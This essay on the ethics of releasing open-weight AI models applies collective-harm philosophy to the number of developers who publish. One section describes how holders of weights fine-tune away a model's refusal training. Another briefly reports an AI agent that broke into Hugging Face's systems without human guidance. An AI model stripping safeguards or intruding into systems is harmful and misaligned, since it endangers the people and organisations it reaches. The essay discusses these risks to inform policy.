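# The ethics of releasing open-weight AI models when the harm depends on how many developers do so

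## Open-weight models and harm that depends on their number

The weights of an AI model are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model only through an app or a paid connection. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing its weights makes the model available to researchers, small companies and poorer countries that could never have paid to train it, but also to anyone who wants to use it for fraud, cyberattacks or worse.

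A developer who considers only the harm its own model could do may miss harm that depends on how many developers publish. A model might do no serious damage if it were the only one of its kind, yet belong to a set of releases that together cause a lot of it. Whether its developer acts wrongly in publishing it is partly a question of moral theory and partly a question of how total harm changes as releases accumulate.

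### Degrees of access and fine-tuning

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risk by more than 100 experts, distinguishes seven levels of access to AI models. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, the public can use it through an app. At the third, other companies' software can send it requests through a channel called an API, and at the fourth, customers can also adjust the model through the API. At all four of these levels the developer keeps the weights, and people generally call the models closed. At the fifth level, anyone can download the weights. The last two levels add the training data and the code, first with restrictions on use and then without.

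People often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually inaccurate. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Many releases also come with conditions. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists licences that require a separate agreement from companies above a certain revenue and others that forbid particular uses. Courts have tested few of these terms.

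Access to the weights matters so much because it allows fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour, and it costs far less than building a model from scratch. Developers use fine-tuning to adapt models for purposes such as working in a minority language or drafting legal documents or medical notes.

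The same technique works against the original developer's safeguards. Most developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Someone who holds the weights can train that refusal away, or fine-tune the model to be better at the harmful task. According to Bengio and colleagues, most users will lack the skill or the motive to do this, but the few who have both are a concern. So testing the model as published isn't enough to show that a release is safe, and the developer also has to consider what a determined person could turn the model into. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for misuse and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

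### Why publication cannot be undone

When the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous flaw, it can correct the copy on its servers, and every user then has the corrected version. It can also monitor requests and block accounts. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all these controls. It can ask the sites that host the files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, to remove them, which deters many casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can keep it and pass it on. A corrected version protects only the people who install it, and a person who wants the dangerous version has no reason to do so. Companies that have built products on the model also inherit its flaws.

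A licence does not solve the problem either. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), points out that limits on use are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that an open model has no "kill switch". Hedlin supports open release, so both supporters and critics accept this point. Some users value the permanence, since a hospital that runs its own copy does not have to worry that the supplier will withdraw it.

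Because released weights are permanent, the number of open models with a given ability can grow but can't reliably shrink. If ten developers together push the world past some danger point, none of them can reverse this by taking down its own model. Any restraint has to come before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives irreversibility as the reason that every decision before release carries extra weight.

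### Who publishes open weights in late 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published Kimi K3 in July 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described it as the largest open-weight model to date, with 2.8 trillion weights. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed on 4 November. Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Zhipu (GLM) also publish models regularly. In the United States, Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have also published open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models and Ergo about six.

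The number of developers on the list matters more here than who leads it. As training costs rose, many observers, including Lambert, expected the field to shrink to a few companies. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#23)*, report that it has grown instead, although a strong model still takes hundreds of millions to billions of dollars in total to develop. Governments may still affect the number of developers. China's commerce ministry has proposed that companies obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad. However, the proposal would automatically approve open-source technology, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think the first reactions to it were overblown.

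### The central case

Suppose that fifteen developers each have a model of roughly the same ability. Each developer tests its own model thoroughly, including versions it has fine-tuned for misuse, and correctly concludes that releasing it would cause no serious harm if nobody else released a comparable model. Each release is then *safe alone*. Suppose also that serious harm begins once ten such models are in circulation. All fifteen developers release their models, so the harm occurs.

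Each developer's finding was and remains correct, but it assumed that the other fourteen would hold back, and no developer published under that condition. Better testing of single models wouldn't have helped unless it had also accounted for the other releases. The case is also hard because each release does some good for students, companies and researchers, which would be lost if nobody published.

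*Act consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if no available alternative would have better consequences, or better expected consequences when the outcome is uncertain. An act consequentialist advising one of the fifteen developers would ask what would change if that developer alone kept its weights private. *Deontology* is the family of views on which some acts are wrong for reasons other than their consequences, for example because they break a promise or treat a person merely as a tool.

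Some deontologists judge an act by its *maxim*, the principle the person acts on, which states what they do, when and for what purpose. All fifteen developers could be acting on the maxim "To attract users, I will publish my model once it passes my own safety tests."

### How harm can depend on the number of releases

In the story of the fifteen developers, there was a sharp danger point at ten. Total harm could depend on the number of releases in other ways, and the effect of one more release would differ in each. The table shows five patterns, with harm in arbitrary units and invented numbers chosen to make the patterns easy to compare.

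| Pattern | Total harm after 1 release | After 4 | After 5 | After 10 | Change made by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal additions | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 | +2 |
| Threshold at five | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | +10 |
| Growing additions | 0 | 6 | 10 | 45 | +4 |
| Saturation | 9 | about 10 | about 10 | about 10 | almost 0 |
| Reversed threshold at five | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

In each of the first four rows, five releases do about 10 units of harm in total, but the fifth release is responsible for anywhere from almost none of it to all of it. Knowing the total is therefore not enough to work out what the last developer contributed, or the reverse.

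If every open image generator attracted its own group of people who make sexual images of others without consent, and these people would not have used a different model, each release would add the same amount of harm as the one before. The type of harm is realistic. Stanford HAI reported in 2024 that open models added considerably to the risk of such images and that good defences looked hard to find. But the assumption that the groups don't overlap is doubtful, because many abusers would switch from one model to another.

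If each release added exactly zero harm, the total would be zero however many developers published. Releases that add equal harm can therefore produce the central case only when each does a little harm, too little for anyone to call serious, and these harms add up. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, in which a long series of slight increases in risk could end with the release of something unacceptably dangerous, although no step looked alarming. Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning for successive open-weight releases. The 2025 edition also says that society may improve its defences quickly enough to keep the added risk low. If it does, ten releases spread over five years could do much less harm than ten in a month.

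In a **threshold** case, no serious harm occurs until the number of releases reaches some point, and then it occurs all at once. For example, a website that tries to catch machine-written reviews might need to build and maintain a separate detector for each model, because each model's text has its own statistical patterns. The staff could handle any one model alone, but if they can maintain only eight detectors, the detectors fall out of date when a ninth model and then a tenth come out. Forged reviews then get through, and customers stop trusting any of the reviews.

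This is the simplest version of the central case, and it is probably too simple. The staff would fall behind gradually, and some forgeries would have slipped past them from the start. Harm is more likely to rise steeply over a range of releases than to jump at a single one, and nobody would reliably know in advance where that range lies. Releases before or after the range still add little harm, so a developer who judges by the early releases will be badly misled about releases within it.

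In the pattern of **growing additions**, each release does more harm than the last. One cause is that people can misuse models in combination even when developers have correctly judged each one safe on its own. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that the effectiveness of safeguards in general becomes uncertain once models interact with other models, tools and people. A set of *n* models contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five models form 10 pairs, ten form 45 and twenty form 190. If a fixed share of pairs allowed a harmful use that neither model allowed alone, doubling the number of models would roughly quadruple the harm.

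The share could be tiny, and many pairs would duplicate one another. But a developer who tests only one model won't find out, because there are no pairs to test. The third row of the table follows this formula, so it starts at zero.

**Saturation.** The first release may do nearly all the harm. Suppose one open model gives amateurs reliable help with a certain kind of cyberattack. That help is now permanently available to anyone who wants it, so a second model with the same ability changes little. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) relies on this idea when it says that a model adds very little *marginal risk* (risk beyond what existing models and tools pose) if it repeats what is already cheap and accessible.

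Saturation is not the central case, because the first release is already unsafe on its own. It still matters here because later developers may sincerely believe they are in this situation. That belief is justified only if the new model really duplicates the old one. A second model may be no more capable than the first but run on a laptop instead of a rack of specialised machines, which would put the attack within reach of many more people.

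Sometimes a few releases are worse than many. Stanford HAI describes the danger of monoculture, in which a great many products depend on the same model and a single flaw disables or exposes all of them. If the world had two open models, most software built on open weights would depend on one or the other, and a flaw in either could affect a large share of it. With thirty in wide use, a flaw in one would affect a smaller share.

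Defence against cyberattacks may be another case. In 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, taking thousands of actions without human guidance and reaching several internal computer clusters. According to *Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development*, the company's investigators completed their analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines, because every other option refused to process the attacker's files. There could be a dangerous stage when attackers have found the few open models that exist and most defenders have not yet adopted them, followed by a safer stage when suitable models are widely available. The incident is weak evidence for this pattern, however, because Hugging Face needed only one suitable open model.

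If a reversed threshold exists, a developer who holds back out of caution might cause harm by helping to keep the world in the dangerous early stage. The number of releases matters just as much as in the fifteen-developer story, but here further releases could reduce the harm.

### Models, users and capability

The number of models is easy to confuse with their number of users and their capability, which also affect harm.

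Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter on open models, describes a crowded field of publishers, with adoption "brutally concentrated" on a few. Downloads of Chinese open-weight language models have passed 10 billion, Xinhua reported in July 2026, and Alibaba's models had more user-made variants than Google's and Meta's combined. A new release from an unknown company might gain a few hundred users, all of whom already had something similar, while a new version of Alibaba's Qwen might gain millions. If the harm comes from users, counting each as one more release would hide most of what matters.

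The number of open-weight releases also depends on what counts as a release. One developer's decision to publish a model can lead to thousands more when other people fine-tune it and upload the results. The decision to publish is the sensible unit for asking what developers should do, but the harm may depend on the number of variants.

Who the users are matters as well as how many there are. On LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, one commenter suggested that learning biology from textbooks and professors, unlike learning it from a model, selects for talented and dedicated people and surrounds them with colleagues who pass on ethical norms and notice signs of danger. Another commenter replied that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited mostly from students at top universities. Conventional training therefore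 doesn't stop everyone who would do harm, though it may still stop many of them.

*When is it important that open weight models aren't released* concludes that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons would cause a large number of deaths in expectation. If this is right, releasing even one such model is dangerous, regardless of how many other developers release theirs. The central case concerns less capable models.

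As models improve, fewer of them may be needed to do the same damage. Four strong models might overwhelm a defence that it would take twenty weak ones to overwhelm. The number of released models and their capability also tend to rise together each year. If serious harm appeared after the tenth release, it would therefore be difficult to tell whether the cause was the total number of models or the tenth model's greater capability. A limit on the number of releases would address the first cause, but the second would require a limit on what any released model can do.

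### A worked example: the 1% catastrophe

The LessWrong discussion followed a post titled *If a little is good, is more better?*, which criticises a common defence of open weights. Defenders argue that teachers and textbooks already teach people the biology they would need to start a pandemic, which is what critics fear a published model will do. So either open weights are acceptable or textbooks are not, they say, and it would be absurd to object to textbooks.

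The post replies that this reasoning assumes costs and benefits grow in proportion to the scale of the activity, which may not be true. Suppose that everyone who learns more biology contributes about equally to medicine, and that one person in 10,000 would use the knowledge to cause a pandemic that destroys everything the others achieved. The chance of disaster is about 1% if 100 people are taught, about 63% if 10,000 are, and nearly 100% if 100,000 are. Teaching a few people can therefore be an excellent idea and teaching everyone a terrible one, even though the individual pupils are no different. The post adds that an activity can also be harmful on a small scale and beneficial on a large one.

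Some commenters doubted the mathematics. If one attempt is worth making on average, they argued, then a thousand attempts should be worth a thousand times as much, unless the danger per attempt increases. The post's author answered with numbers. Each draw has a 99% chance of a benefit worth 2. It has a 1% chance of a catastrophe worth −100, which also wipes out every benefit, and the danger per draw never changes. One draw is worth

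0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98,

which is positive. A thousand draws are worth about −99.9, because a thousand draws without a catastrophe almost never happen.

The post is about people who gain an ability. Treating each draw as an open-weight release is an adaptation of it, but the formula carries over unchanged. For *k* releases, the chance that all of them pass without catastrophe is 0.99^*k*, in which case the total benefit is 2*k*. Otherwise the result is −100. The expected value is therefore

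0.99^*k* × 2*k* − (1 − 0.99^*k*) × 100 = 0.99^*k* (2*k* + 100) − 100.

| Releases | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of them all | Change made by the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.98 | +0.98 |
| 25 | 22.2% | 16.67 | +0.39 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 21.00 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 52.9% | 17.65 | −0.24 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.81 | −0.37 |
| 124 | 71.2% | 0.08 | −0.43 |
| 125 | 71.5% | −0.35 | −0.43 |

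The expected value rises to a peak of about 21 at 49 releases, stays there for the fiftieth and then falls. If *k* releases have gone well, one more brings an expected gain of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. It also carries a 1% chance of losing 100 plus all the benefit accumulated so far, which is an expected loss of 0.01 × (2*k* + 100). After 49 releases the accumulated benefit is 98, so the expected loss from the fiftieth is also 1.98 and the expected value doesn't change. From the fifty-first on, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain because each release still has a 1% chance of causing the loss, but more accumulated benefit is at stake.

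In the example, any total from 51 to 124 releases is better in expectation than none, but each release after the fiftieth lowers the expected value. The fifty-first lowers it by only about 0.01 and the hundredth by 0.37. After 100 releases the expected value is still 9.81, but by the 124th almost all of the 21 reached at fifty is gone. A favourable record for open release as a whole is therefore no evidence that the next release is a good idea.

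This example only partly matches the central case, because a release with a 1% chance of catastrophe is not really safe, even alone. The claim that it is worth making alone is weaker, and many people would refuse that risk for any ordinary benefit.

The result also depends on the assumed probabilities and benefits. If each release has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, even the first has a slightly negative expected value. If the chance is 0.1%, total expected value peaks at about 950 releases. At 1%, releases beyond the hundredth are not worthwhile however large the benefit of each, because every new release puts the benefits of the earlier ones at risk. If later releases do less good than earlier ones, as a commenter on the post thought likely in practice, the peak comes after fewer releases.

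The most questionable assumption is that each release carries an independent risk. Comparable models have comparable abilities, so perhaps either all of them make a catastrophe possible or none do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they do, and that the first release settles whether the catastrophe happens. Then *k* releases are worth 1.98*k* − 1 in expectation. That is 0.98 for one release, the same as before, but 98 for fifty instead of 21, and the value keeps rising with each further release. This is saturation, with the whole risk in the first release. A developer who studied one model in isolation would get 0.98 in both versions and could not tell which was true.

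## Judging a release by the difference it makes

An act consequentialist asks what would have changed if one developer alone had kept its weights private. After the fact, nothing would have changed in the central case, because the other fourteen releases would have been more than enough to cause the harm. This seems to excuse all fifteen developers. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, describes two ways to answer such an excuse. One can argue that the act does make a difference, or accept that it doesn't and look for some other reason against it. An act consequentialist has to take the first, usually by pointing out that people rarely know in advance how many others will act as they do.

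### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the best-known version of this reply. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises. But a customer who has no idea how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25 = 1 more chicken raised and killed. If its suffering outweighs the good of the meal, the customer should eat something else. The size of the crate doesn't matter, since a crate of 100 would lower the chance to 1 in 100 but raise the number of chickens ordered to 100.

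Kagan calls threshold cases of this kind *triggering cases*. If *n* acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of making the difference, the expected harm of each act is *B*/*n* and its benefit is *g*/*n*. If the acts do more harm than good in total, each also does more harm than good in expectation.

Whether a buyer makes a difference depends on the total number of buyers, not on the buyer's place in the queue. Kagan first blames the 25th customer, then corrects this. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, each of them makes the difference, because the butcher would not reorder if any one of them stayed away. If 67 people buy one, nobody makes a difference, not even the fiftieth customer, because the next person in the queue would have been the fiftieth instead.

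Suppose there are ten developers. Each release does 20 units of good for the world, and the tenth triggers a harm of 1,000. A developer who knows nothing about the others' plans might think every number of other releases, from none to nine, equally likely. Its own release then makes the difference only if all nine others publish, which has a probability of 1/10. The expected harm is 1/10 × 1,000 = 100 and the benefit is 20, so releasing is wrong. The other nine developers can reach the same answer by the same calculation.

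This is the act-consequentialist position at its strongest. It implies that each release is wrong without appealing to groups or rules, and it would do so whenever the chance of making the difference exceeded 2%, the point at which the expected harm equals the benefit. But if all ten developers follow it, nobody releases a model, and the world loses the 180 units of good that nine harmless releases would have brought.

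### When the count is public

Developers usually announce their releases, so suppose they all know how many models are out and that the harm begins at ten. The first nine developers can then publish, each adding a benefit of 20. A tenth release would add 20 but cause a harm of 1,000, so the tenth developer must hold back. The total benefit is 180, with no harm.

Kagan accepts this kind of exception. A customer who knew for certain that the butcher reorders after every 25 chickens sold, and that exactly 66 other people would buy one that day, could buy the sixty-seventh without adding to any chicken's suffering. Kagan thinks shoppers rarely know both facts, but for a few AI developers at least one of the corresponding facts, the number of releases so far, is public.

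The threshold is much harder to know. Suppose it is equally likely to be any number from six to fifteen. The first five releases are still harmless. The sixth has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering the harm, so its expected harm is again 100, and the developers should stop at five.

| What each developer knows | Who may release | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the others' releases | Nobody | 0 |
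| The count, and that the threshold is between six and fifteen | The first five | 100 |
| The count, and that the threshold is ten | The first nine | 180 |

The figures in the table assume that the remaining developers will hold back when they should. If the threshold is ten and the tenth developer might publish regardless, the ninth has to take that into account, because the harm occurs only if both publish. The ninth release still adds 20, but it also makes a tenth release disastrous instead of harmless. If the tenth developer is more than 2% likely to publish anyway, the ninth should hold back too. Earlier developers have to consider the same risk, although more of the others would have to be reckless before an early release did any damage.

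### Buffers and distance from the threshold

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know too much for Kagan's calculation to work. In one example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. He would print more only if sales rose above 18,000. A single purchase could in principle cross that threshold, but anyone who knows these figures knows that sales almost certainly won't land on exactly 18,001. The expected effect of buying one shirt is therefore practically zero, far less than one extra shirt.

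The unsold shirts act as a buffer between what customers do and what Richard does. According to Budolfson, real supply chains have many buffers like this, such as meat that a wholesaler fails to sell and passes on to a dog-food plant. People who knew only the average effect of an act could reasonably assume a chance of 1 in *n*. But once they have evidence that the threshold is far away, they have to use the chance that this evidence supports, which may be far too small to make the act wrong.

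Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* defends a modified version of the standard view. Buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, so a purchase that does cross one tends to have a larger effect. To conclude that a purchase has no expected effect, a shopper would need to know roughly where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy. Budolfson gives us this information about Richard's shirts, but Hedden argues that nobody has it about the world's chicken farms and that even industry experts couldn't work it out. Someone with full information would usually find that their act made no difference, but in the rare case where the total is right at a threshold, they would find that it made a very large one.

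Hedden also concedes that whether Kagan's argument works depends on the evidence. Someone who knows they are nowhere near a threshold may go ahead, and Hedden thinks we would often say this anyway. For example, few of us grow food, and it would be terrible if nobody did, but nobody thinks each of us is therefore obliged to farm.

When there are only a handful of developers, Budolfson's objection is correct about early releases but weak about later ones. If two comparable models are out and good evidence puts the danger point at ten or more, the third developer isn't in the position of Kagan's customer. By the eighth release, most of the buffer that protected the third is gone. Buffers are also reassuring only while other people's behaviour is stable and predictable, as the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) points out. Richard can rely on sales that have stayed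 within the same range for years, but the number of open-weight developers has been growing, so last year's number of releases is a poor guide to next year's.

Hedden's defence relies on ignorance. Developers know more than shoppers do about how many others have acted, but no more about the threshold at which harm occurs. That puts them in the middle row of the table, where they can publish freely for a while but have to stop well before the harm is certain.

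### Is the expected-value test too weak or too strict?

Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* raises a different difficulty. Ms Lavish takes her SUV for a pleasure drive every Sunday, often flies away for the weekend and heats an indoor pool. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, walks or cycles almost everywhere and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment, they have the same expected value. The chance of making climate change worse must then be either large enough to condemn both drives or too small to count against either. Nefsky finds both results implausible and suggests that the obligation may be to avoid emitting too much over time.

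In the parallel case for AI, a company publishes twenty models a year and a university group publishes one. If the models are equally capable and have equally many users, an act consequentialist has to judge the group's release as harshly as any one of the company's, which may seem unfair. But Nefsky's complaint depends on the chance of harm being tiny. She says that if each drive had a fairly high chance of doing substantial harm, it would not be implausible to forbid even rare ones. A 1 in 10 chance of triggering a harm of 1,000 fits that description, so the fact that the university group rarely takes such risks is not a good reason to exempt it.

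Another of Nefsky's objections concerns harms that grow by steps too small for anyone to notice. Kagan discusses a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch raises the current so little that the victim can't feel the change, but the pain is terrible when all of them are on. If no switch made the pain any worse, flipping one would not carry even a small chance of causing a large harm, and an act consequentialist would have no objection to it. Kagan replies that at least one switch must make a difference. The victim says "no" when asked about pain at the start and "yes" at the end, so the answer must change at some switch.

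According to Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Nefsky responds that this is an ancient paradox about vague words such as "heap", which Kagan has used without solving. Hedden has a better argument, which doesn't depend on what the victim says. If each state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. The last is more painful, so at least one switch must increase the pain, even if the victim can't tell which.

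The dispute matters little for the developer of a major model, whose release isn't comparable to one switch in a thousand. It matters more for the thousands of people who fine-tune a published model and upload their variants, because one more variant may make a spam filter or a fraud detector worse by an amount that no test could measure. If Hedden is right, the uploader should still count that harm, or the chance of a larger one.

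### How early releases affect later ones

Kagan allowed the sixty-seventh purchase only on the assumption that it wouldn't encourage anyone else to eat chicken, and he noted that such influence is often significant and may be decisive. Nefsky thinks most people have only a tiny chance of influencing enough others to affect the climate. But if ten companies compete for the same users and follow one another's announcements, one company's decision to publish may easily change another's.

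An act consequentialist counts that influence as a consequence of the release, in the same way as any other effect. Suppose that seven of the ten developers have published, the threshold is still ten, and the eighth is deciding. Its own release would be harmless and would do 20 units of good. However, there is a 5% chance that both remaining developers would publish in response so as not to lose users, while neither would publish if the eighth held back. Their two releases would add 40 units of good and trigger the harm of 1,000. The expected value of the eighth release is therefore

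20 + 0.05 × (40 − 1,000) = −28,

and it is wrong, even though eight models do no harm. A developer who looked only at the count would have approved it.

An early release can also discourage later ones. If a good free model already serves most of the people who want one, a rival may have less to gain by publishing its own, so the early release could lower the final number of releases. A developer can't tell whether its influence is good or bad without looking at what its rivals are likely to do. Other developers are responsible for their own decisions, but an act consequentialist still has to count this influence, because those decisions are part of what will happen if this developer publishes.

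### When each developer acts rightly and the result is bad

Unlike the earlier examples, the story of the fifteen had no developer whose choice decided whether the harm occurred. The harm was *overdetermined*, meaning that more developers had published than it took to cause it. Six of them would have had to hold back to bring the number below ten.

The smallest version of the problem has two developers. If either releases its model, 100 units of harm follow, and the harm is no greater if both do. Each release also does 1 unit of good.

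| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0 | −99 |
| **A releases** | −99 | −98 |

Suppose A and B both release. If A alone had held back, the result would have been −99 instead of −98, so A did the best it could given what B did. The same is true of B. Both therefore acted rightly by the act-consequentialist test, even though the result would have been 0 if both had held back.

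*Doing Wrong with Others* (Baum, 2025) quotes an example of this pattern that Allan Gibbard published in 1965. Jones and Smith sit in separate booths, each with a button. If both are holding their buttons down at ten o'clock, they get cake and ice cream. If only one is, both get an electric shock, and if neither is, nothing happens. When neither presses, they miss the cake and ice cream even though each has done the best he could given the other's choice, because pressing alone would have given both a shock.

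Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), which centres on a case with the same structure, distinguishes whether a group in which everyone satisfies act utilitarianism *can* produce the best possible result from whether it is *certain* to. Such a group can, because A and B would also each be acting rightly if they both held back, but it isn't certain to. So an act consequentialist can't promise that if every developer does what is right, things will go as well as they could.

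How much this matters in practice depends on what the developers expect. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) distinguishes what would be right if a person knew all the relevant facts from what is right given the evidence. People can only use the evidence to decide what to do. Let *p* be the chance that B holds back, whatever A does. A's expected result is −99(1 − *p*) from holding back and −99*p* − 98(1 − *p*) from releasing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1%, so A should release only if it is more than 99% sure that B will. At even odds, the expected result is −49.5 from holding back and −98.5 from releasing.

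This result is much better for act consequentialism than it looks from the table. The bad outcome can persist among well-informed act consequentialists only if each is almost certain that the other will publish. Parfit adds that people who know they share the same aim can often predict that everyone will choose the option that is best for all. Visible releases also help, because if A goes first and holds back, B will see this and hold back too. If A goes first and publishes, B loses nothing by following, and A's release has made the outcome worse by 99. The danger is greater when developers choose at the same time or misjudge one another.

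Regan's remedy has two steps. Each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then does its part in that group's best plan, given how everyone else will behave. Two willing developers would both hold back, but a developer whose rival was determined to publish could publish too. Hayward also argues, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, that altruists who each do their individual best can do worse than altruists who reason as a team, and concludes that utilitarians need both kinds of reason.

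Parfit thought it was enough to add that if both developers publish, each acts rightly but together they act wrongly, because together they could have done better. These judgments are consistent, just as people who are each weak can be strong together. But A and B can't use the addition to decide what to do, and Parfit accepted that it wasn't meant to guide them, since only individuals make decisions or deserve blame. Anyone who thinks both developers have done something blameworthy has to find the reason outside act consequentialism.

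### "If I don't, someone else will"

In the two-developer case, both releases happen. Often only one developer has released a model or is about to, and it says that another company would publish a similar one anyway. Baum calls this *pre-emption*, because one cause acts before another that could have produced the same effect.

The usual example is Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, another chemist will take the job. Venkatesh argues that expected value doesn't help here. By stipulation, somebody will do the work whether or not George accepts, so his accepting doesn't make it more likely. If the other chemist would do equivalent work, an act consequentialist has no objection to George taking the job.

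In an influential 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover distinguished the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Against the second excuse, he imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next time, each bandit takes a little from every bowl, so each villager loses as much as before but no single theft makes a noticeable difference. It would be absurd to conclude that the bandits did no harm the second time. The example doesn't refute the first excuse, because it may well be true that someone else would have stolen the food.

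Whether the harm would happen anyway depends on the facts, and a developer must be nearly certain of it to justify a release on those grounds. Suppose that nine models are out, the threshold for 1,000 units of harm is ten, and two more developers have comparable models. If the eleventh developer is certain to publish whatever the tenth does, the harm will happen anyway, and the tenth may as well release its model and add 20 units of good. If the eleventh has a 90% chance of publishing, a release by the tenth raises the chance of harm from 90% to 100%, which adds 100 units of expected harm for 20 units of good. The good outweighs the added harm only if the eleventh's chance of publishing is above 98%.

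Sometimes the excuse is true only because both developers use it. If the tenth developer publishes because the eleventh will, and the eleventh publishes because the tenth will, each may be right about the other, but the result is the −98 outcome in the two-developer table.

George might add that it is better for him to take the job than to leave it to a more enthusiastic chemist. Baum points out that in this version George does make a difference for the better, because he keeps the enthusiast out. A careful AI developer could make the same argument about a careless rival, but it holds only if the careful release takes away the rival's users or its reason to publish. George filled the only job, whereas publishing a model doesn't stop anyone else from publishing another, so the careful developer's release will usually be in addition to the careless one's.

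Sometimes another developer would have caused the same harm, but later. Nefsky reports Budolfson's argument that a car journey which pushes emissions over a threshold brings the harm forward only imperceptibly, because so many other people are emitting too. But comparable AI models come out weeks or months apart, which is long enough to matter. Venkatesh similarly argues that slowing the pace of emissions may reduce the harm even if the total stays the same.

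The value of delaying a release depends on what would end the harm. Suppose a release starts a wave of fraud that causes 40 units of harm a month, and a rival would have started it three months later. If banks are already building a defence that will be ready on a fixed date, releasing now adds three months of fraud, or 120 units. If the banks will start work only when the fraud appears and will then need a year, the total is 480 units either way, but the harm comes three months sooner. A developer who says the harm was coming anyway is therefore right only in the second case, and even then the victims lose three months in which they could have prepared.

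The same reasoning reduces the benefits. If a rival's model would have served the same students and companies three months later, the earlier release adds only three months of use. By Raschka's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo. If Amazon kept up its pace and went on publishing, then without Moonshot's release an open model of that ability would have arrived about three months later, or sooner if another Chinese developer had got there first. Act consequentialists would judge Moonshot's decision by what happens in those months and by its lasting effects, including its influence on other developers. Moonshot can't claim credit for all the model's benefits while dismissing the harm as something that would have happened anyway.

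## Comparing a release with what is already available

To apply the act-consequentialist test, a developer has to estimate how many others will publish, how they will react and where the danger begins. OpenAI and DeepSeek have both relied on a simpler test, asking what people could do with a model that they can't do with existing models and tools. The answer is the release's marginal risk, and the developer publishes if that risk is small enough.

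Act consequentialism and the marginal-risk test can give different results for the same release. An act consequentialist compares everything that would happen after the release with everything that would happen without it, including a rival's launch next month and any releases that this one provokes. The marginal-risk test compares the model only with what is already public on the day of its release.

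### How the test works

Early arguments about open weights often relied on demonstrations that a model could do something alarming, such as write a convincing scam email. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, whose research is the basis of the 2024 Stanford HAI article, objected that such a demonstration proves little unless someone compares the model with a search engine. They found that existing research was insufficient to show how much risk open models added, and they proposed six steps for assessing it better. A developer worried about fake invoices would apply the steps as follows.

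1. Identify the threat, here criminals who email fake invoices to companies' accounts departments.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Criminals already write such emails by hand or with closed chatbots.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and a phone call to the supplier before any large payment.
4. Look for evidence of added risk, for example by testing whether staff pay more often when an open model has written the email.
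5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with whatever the model adds.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as the assumption that spam filters will keep up.

The fourth step may show that the difficulty of writing good prose was never the obstacle, because the phone call exposes a well-written fake as easily as a clumsy one.

Kapoor and colleagues designed these steps for assessing evidence. A developer who wants a decision rule also has to specify which models and tools count as already available (the baseline) and how much extra risk is acceptable (the allowance).

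### The case for ignoring risks that already exist

The best argument for the rule is that restricting what people already have prevents no harm. Suppose a model that writes convincing fake invoices has been available to download for a year. If a second developer keeps an equally good model private, criminals will go on using the first model. No victim is safer, and the students and small companies who would have preferred the second model can't use it.

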